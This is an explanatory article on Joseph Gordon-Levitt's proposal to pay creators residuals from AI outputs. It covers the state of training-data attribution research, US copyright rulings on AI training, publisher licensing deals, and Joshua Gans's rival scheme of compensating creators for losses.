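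## What became of the proposal, 2025 to December 2026

In March 2025, OpenAI and Google asked the White House to make it easier to train AI on copyrighted work, arguing that American companies needed this to stay ahead of China. TheWrap's *High Anxiety* reported that Gordon-Levitt and more than 400 other people in entertainment signed an open letter against the idea. The signatories wanted AI companies to negotiate licenses with copyright holders. This was less than Gordon-Levitt had asked for in his op-ed, because the copyright holders in film are usually the studios, not the writers and actors.

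His own idea was more ambitious. He told TheWrap he was intrigued by a scheme in which an AI company would pay creators whenever their work contributed to an output, much as Spotify pays musicians when it plays their songs.

That November, at Web Summit, Gordon-Levitt criticized the licensing deals that some news organizations had signed with AI companies. He called them "one and done buyouts" that forgave years of "theft", though he admitted that he had only read about them. He wanted a system that would identify which training data had been particularly important to an output, find the advertising revenue from that output, and share it with the data's creator. Taken literally, this would exclude subscription revenue, so creators would receive nothing for answers shown without ads.

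He gave his fullest description of the proposal at Sundance in January 2026, according to HitRecord's *Hollywood Reporter* transcript. He said that when a model generates something, the system should calculate which inputs it used, "rank the importance of those inputs and pay people accordingly." He compared this to YouTube, which he said splits its ad revenue evenly with creators.

Spotify and YouTube are easier cases, though. Spotify records which song it played, and YouTube records which video an ad ran with and whose account posted it. An AI-generated film comes with no record of whose work contributed to it. Gordon-Levitt acknowledged at Sundance that AI companies had not yet built the technology to connect outputs to inputs.

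He also had to answer the argument about competition with China. He recalled a Silicon Valley figure telling a room of entertainers that AI companies had no time to work out how to pay them. Fortune reported that at a conference in December 2025, an audience member told him that privacy rules had wrecked the American facial recognition industry and let China take the lead within six months. Gordon-Levitt thought the argument was partly right, but he expected AI to advance gradually, with no single moment at which one country wins. He could have answered without relying on a forecast that residuals come due only once a model is earning money, so they would not delay its training. But residuals would leave companies with less to spend on the next model, and requiring permission, which he now also wanted, could cause delays.

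Gordon-Levitt co-founded the Creators Coalition on AI in 2025, and its aims include fair compensation. In March 2026 a United Nations forum appointed him to a voluntary role as its advocate for "human-centric digital governance", according to The A.V. Club's *Joseph Gordon-Levitt, in his new U.N.-appointed role, addresses AI impact*. Both positions gave him more places to argue for his proposal, but no power to make companies pay.

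### Whether anyone can trace an output to its sources

In 2023, Gordon-Levitt conceded that the tracking technology did not exist. Researchers have since built much of it, but it does not yet work well enough to base payments on.

The most ambitious approach is influence estimation. In principle, you would train a model, train it again without one film, and compare the two. If the second model were less likely to produce a particular output, the film contributed to it. But nobody can afford to retrain a large model once for every work it learned from, so the methods approximate the answer:

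1. Calculate how the training example pushed the model's parameters, the internal numbers that determine what it produces.
2. Calculate which changes to the parameters would make the output more likely.
3. Compare the two, allowing for how sensitive the model is to each kind of change.

If the two point the same way, the example gets a high score. If they point in opposite directions, the score is negative.

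The calculation takes a lot of computing power because each push can involve billions of numbers. Storing them all takes too much space, and compressing them makes the scores less accurate. *LoRIF* (2026) reports scores for a model with 70 billion parameters, but they cover only 3.8 million examples from fine-tuning, a later and much smaller stage of training. The main stage can involve trillions of tokens, which are words or pieces of words.

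A simpler approach is matching, which searches the training data for works that resemble the output. With text, a program can look for long passages that appear word for word in both. Such a match is good evidence of copying but a poor measure of influence, since a stock phrase may appear in thousands of books and a work can influence the output without being copied.

*STRIDE* (2026) shows how much textual similarity and real influence can differ. The study trained language models of four sizes, the largest with 1.38 billion parameters, and used 256 subsets of the training data to check how well different methods predicted real influence on 500 test queries. For the largest model, a method that compares texts by their distinctive shared words had a correlation of only 0.09 with real influence, where 1 would be perfect. The study's own method, which estimates influence by perturbing subsets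 of the data, did better than its rivals and took 9.9 hours. That is about 71 seconds per query for a model that is tiny by commercial standards, although some of the time may be preparation that doesn't need repeating.

*Tracing Inputs, Verifying Outputs* (2026), a paper on music generation, describes a third approach, recording which pieces of music the system used while generating a song. These records can be audited, which makes them a sound basis for payment. But they don't cover what the system learned beforehand, which is mostly what Gordon-Levitt's complaint is about. The paper describes estimates of that earlier influence as "not yet reliable enough."

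Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *What's a Credit Worth?*, directly tested whether the estimates could support royalties. They trained an audio model further on the catalogs of 22 artists, then retrained it 22 times, leaving out a different artist each time, to measure what each catalog contributed to 200 generated pieces. They compared these measurements with the scores from two influence methods. In a second experiment, they used a model that writes melodies and harmonies as notes, along with two other methods.

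| | Audio | Notes |
|---|---|---|
| Artists' catalogs | 22 | 100 |
| Difference in scale between the two methods' scores | About 1,000 times | About 10 trillion times |
| Artists whose scores were accurate enough for royalties | At most 1 | 0 |

In their framework, an artist receives a fixed fee plus a royalty on the revenue that the scores attribute to their catalog. The royalty rate depends on how accurate the scores are and how much the artist dislikes an unpredictable income:

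royalty rate = informativeness of the scores ÷ aversion to risk

Informativeness is 1 for a perfect score and 0 for a useless one. For the median artist in the audio test, the signal was about a twentieth as strong as the noise, which gives an informativeness of about 0.05. With a risk aversion of 2, a level the study uses, the royalty rate is about 2.4%, compared with 50% if the scores were perfect, so nearly all the artist's pay would come from the fixed fee. Zhang and colleagues estimate that the signal would have to be 25 to 40 times stronger relative to the noise to get even half the possible benefit of better attribution.

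This is awkward for Gordon-Levitt, because a fixed fee looks a lot like the buyouts he opposes. But the same model fits his view that companies won't offer residuals unless a law makes them. In the model, a company that cared only about its profit would choose a fixed fee however good the scores were, because it would have to compensate artists for the risk that comes with a royalty. And because the noise comes from the scores, it would not affect a recurring payment that ignored them, such as an equal share for every work on a list.

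Ranking the inputs, as he suggested at Sundance, would not be enough to set payments either. Three films that an AI ranks first, second and third might deserve 90%, 9% and 1% of the money, or 35%, 33% and 32%. The two audio methods in Zhang and colleagues' study ranked contributions about equally well, but their scores would have led to very different payments. *Fast Data Attribution for Text-to-Image Models* (2025) gets some of its speed by learning only the ranking, and it acknowledges that this may lose the degree of influence.

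The scores can also favor the same few works. *Functional Dependency beyond Similarity* (2026) notes that, in earlier studies, the same handful of training examples ranked as the most influential for almost any output. If payments followed those scores, the owners of a few songs could collect from nearly everything the AI made, perhaps because of a quirk in the scoring.

### What the courts have decided

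AI companies have less reason to pay for the work they train on if the law lets them use it for free. In June 2025, Judge William Alsup ruled that training Anthropic's models on copyrighted books was fair use but that building a library of pirated books was not, according to Techdirt's *Judge Alsup* (2025). Another California judge ruled for Meta the same month but said such copying would often be illegal, according to The Rio Times's *Where US Courts Stand on AI Training* (2026).

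Anthropic agreed that September to pay $1.5 billion to settle the authors' and publishers' case (Goldstein and Salib, 2025, *Copyright Should Not Protect Artists From Artificial Intelligence*). That comes to about $3,000 a book, far more than most payments imagined for AI residuals. Unlike a residual, the settlement is a one-time payment that doesn't depend on how much Anthropic's models earn, and Anthropic is paying it because of where it got the books. By Alsup's reasoning, a company that bought one copy of each book and trained on it would owe the authors nothing beyond their usual cut of that sale.

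In the first appeals court ruling, on 29 September 2026, the Third Circuit held that the AI company ROSS Intelligence had infringed copyright by training a legal search tool on headnotes from Westlaw, Thomson Reuters' research service. Headnotes are short summaries of the points of law in a judgment. Judge Montgomery-Reeves (2026), in *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. Ross Intelligence Inc*, called the dispute "no more than an ordinary copyright case", in which ROSS had used Thomson Reuters' material to try to compete with it directly.

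Commentators disagree about how much the ruling helps writers and actors. *Fair Use Analysis in ‘Thomson Reuters’ Should Have Generative AI Defendants Worried* (Madigan, 2026) gives the view of the Copyright Alliance, which represents rights holders. Authors Alliance's *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026) argues that the court misapplied the merger doctrine and should not have protected the headnotes. Under that doctrine, copyright doesn't cover wording when there are only a few ways to express an idea.

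The case also differs from those against chatbot makers because ROSS's tool did not generate text, and it competed with Westlaw more directly than a chatbot competes with any one novel, as Jahner (2026) pointed out in *First AI Copyright Appeal’s Reach Hinges on Market Impact Issue* before the ruling. Its relevance to Gordon-Levitt's proposal is further limited because Thomson Reuters brought the case, so any damages will go to the company and not to the editors who wrote the headnotes.

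The combined lawsuits against OpenAI were still pending in November 2026. The authors and publishers suing OpenAI are relying on a newer theory called market dilution, which holds that AI can harm the market for a work by flooding it with competing material, even if none of that material copies the work. This theory is the closest any of these cases comes to Gordon-Levitt's own complaint. Authors Alliance filed a brief against it, and 55 other outside parties have commented on the litigation, according to *The Big Amici Party in the OpenAI Copyright Infringement Litigation* (Kang, 2026).

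Gordon-Levitt had hoped in 2023 that Washington would deal with the problem. Instead, the Justice Department filed a brief in the OpenAI litigation supporting fair use. Techdirt praised the brief's legal analysis but distrusted the department's motives. The idea of paying creators has met more sympathy in Australia. Bansal (2026) reports in *AI is learning from creators’ work* that a parliamentary committee there backed payment for creators whose work trains AI, though its support is still far from a law.

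### Who gets paid under the licensing deals

The law professor Matthew Sag writes that OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google have signed content deals worth hundreds of millions of dollars with the Associated Press, News Corp, Condé Nast, Reddit and others since mid-2023. He warns against treating these deals as proof that companies could license all their training data. Several are mainly for reliable access to a site's data, or for letting a chatbot look up current articles when it answers a question.

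The agreements are with publishers and platforms, so they don't by themselves entitle a journalist to anything, let alone a recurring share. Reddit is an extreme case because it gets paid for its users' posts even though it doesn't own the copyright in them.

Stock photography has something closer to AI residuals. Shutterstock's Contributor Fund shares revenue with the photographers whose pictures train its AI, and Luo and colleagues based the payment scheme in their economic model on it. Shutterstock has an advantage over a general chatbot because it already has an account for every photographer and a record of every picture they uploaded.

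Luo and colleagues also modeled what happens if such a fund pays creators according to how much each improves the AI, which is closer to what Gordon-Levitt described at Sundance. The stronger creator then gets more of the money. In some versions of the model, a weaker creator who has already lost her sales to the AI no longer earns enough from her data to stay on the platform. Paying this way may be fairer, but it could give the least to the creators who most need the "economic relief" his op-ed promised.

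### A rival proposal: pay for losses

Joshua Gans, an economist at the University of Toronto, would pay creators for what AI costs them instead of giving them a share of what it earns. He set this out in an essay called "Permission to Learn", published on 28 October 2026. As Brinsa (2026), in *Involuntary Credit*, describes it, AI companies could train on any content without asking. Creators could not refuse, but once a model was in use, those whose losses exceeded a threshold could recover their lost profits:

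compensation = what the creator would have earned without the AI − what the creator earned

Suppose the threshold is $10,000, and an illustrator who would have made $60,000 this year without AI made $47,000. She can claim the full $13,000 she lost. Another illustrator who lost $9,000 gets nothing.

The case for this starts from the difficulty of asking permission. In an earlier essay, *How should we deal with copyright and AI?*, Gans thought ordinary copyright worked well for small AI models, because a company training one on a few sources can negotiate with their owners. A large model uses so much material that each piece is worth very little, and nobody can tell in advance whose business it will hurt. In *Copyright Policy Options for Generative Artificial Intelligence*, Gans (2026) assumes that negotiation over large models is impossible and shows that paying afterwards can then leave society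 better off than either full copyright or none.

Unlike AI residuals, Gans's plan would pay nothing to a retired screenwriter who had lost no income, but it might pay thousands of dollars, rather than a few cents, to an illustrator whose commissions had stopped. The plan therefore addresses Gordon-Levitt's worry about threatened jobs better than his own remedy does, at least for people who sell their own work. It does less for the principle that people should share in what their work earns, because an AI company that caused no large losses could make billions and owe nothing.

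Gans mainly wants people to still have a reason to create. On that view, there is little point in paying for films that already exist. Goldstein and Salib write more bluntly that intellectual property law is not meant "to function as a welfare scheme for artists." These arguments don't refute Gordon-Levitt's claim, which is about fairness, but they explain why some economists and lawyers are unmoved by it.

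His plan avoids tracing outputs to training data, but it requires estimating what the illustrator would have earned without AI, which may be just as hard. Her income may have fallen for other reasons, such as a client going bankrupt or tastes changing. If she lost work to five AI services, someone also has to divide the bill among them.

Brinsa's main objection is that creators would have to pay to prove their own losses. If an expert charges $15,000 to prove a loss of $13,000, the illustrator's right isn't worth using. The economic model leaves out this cost because it assumes that everyone can see the harm once the AI is released. Gans conceded in the earlier essay that smaller creators might struggle to get what they are owed. AI residuals have an advantage here because creators would not have to prove a loss to receive them.

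Both proposals need Congress to act, but Brinsa points out a danger particular to Gans's. A court could allow training without permission by ruling that it is fair use, while only Congress could create the new right to compensation. Creators might therefore lose the power to object and get nothing in return. Gans has submitted a brief in the OpenAI litigation, and on 30 October OpenAI included it in a collection of excerpts from 20 filings that support fair use.
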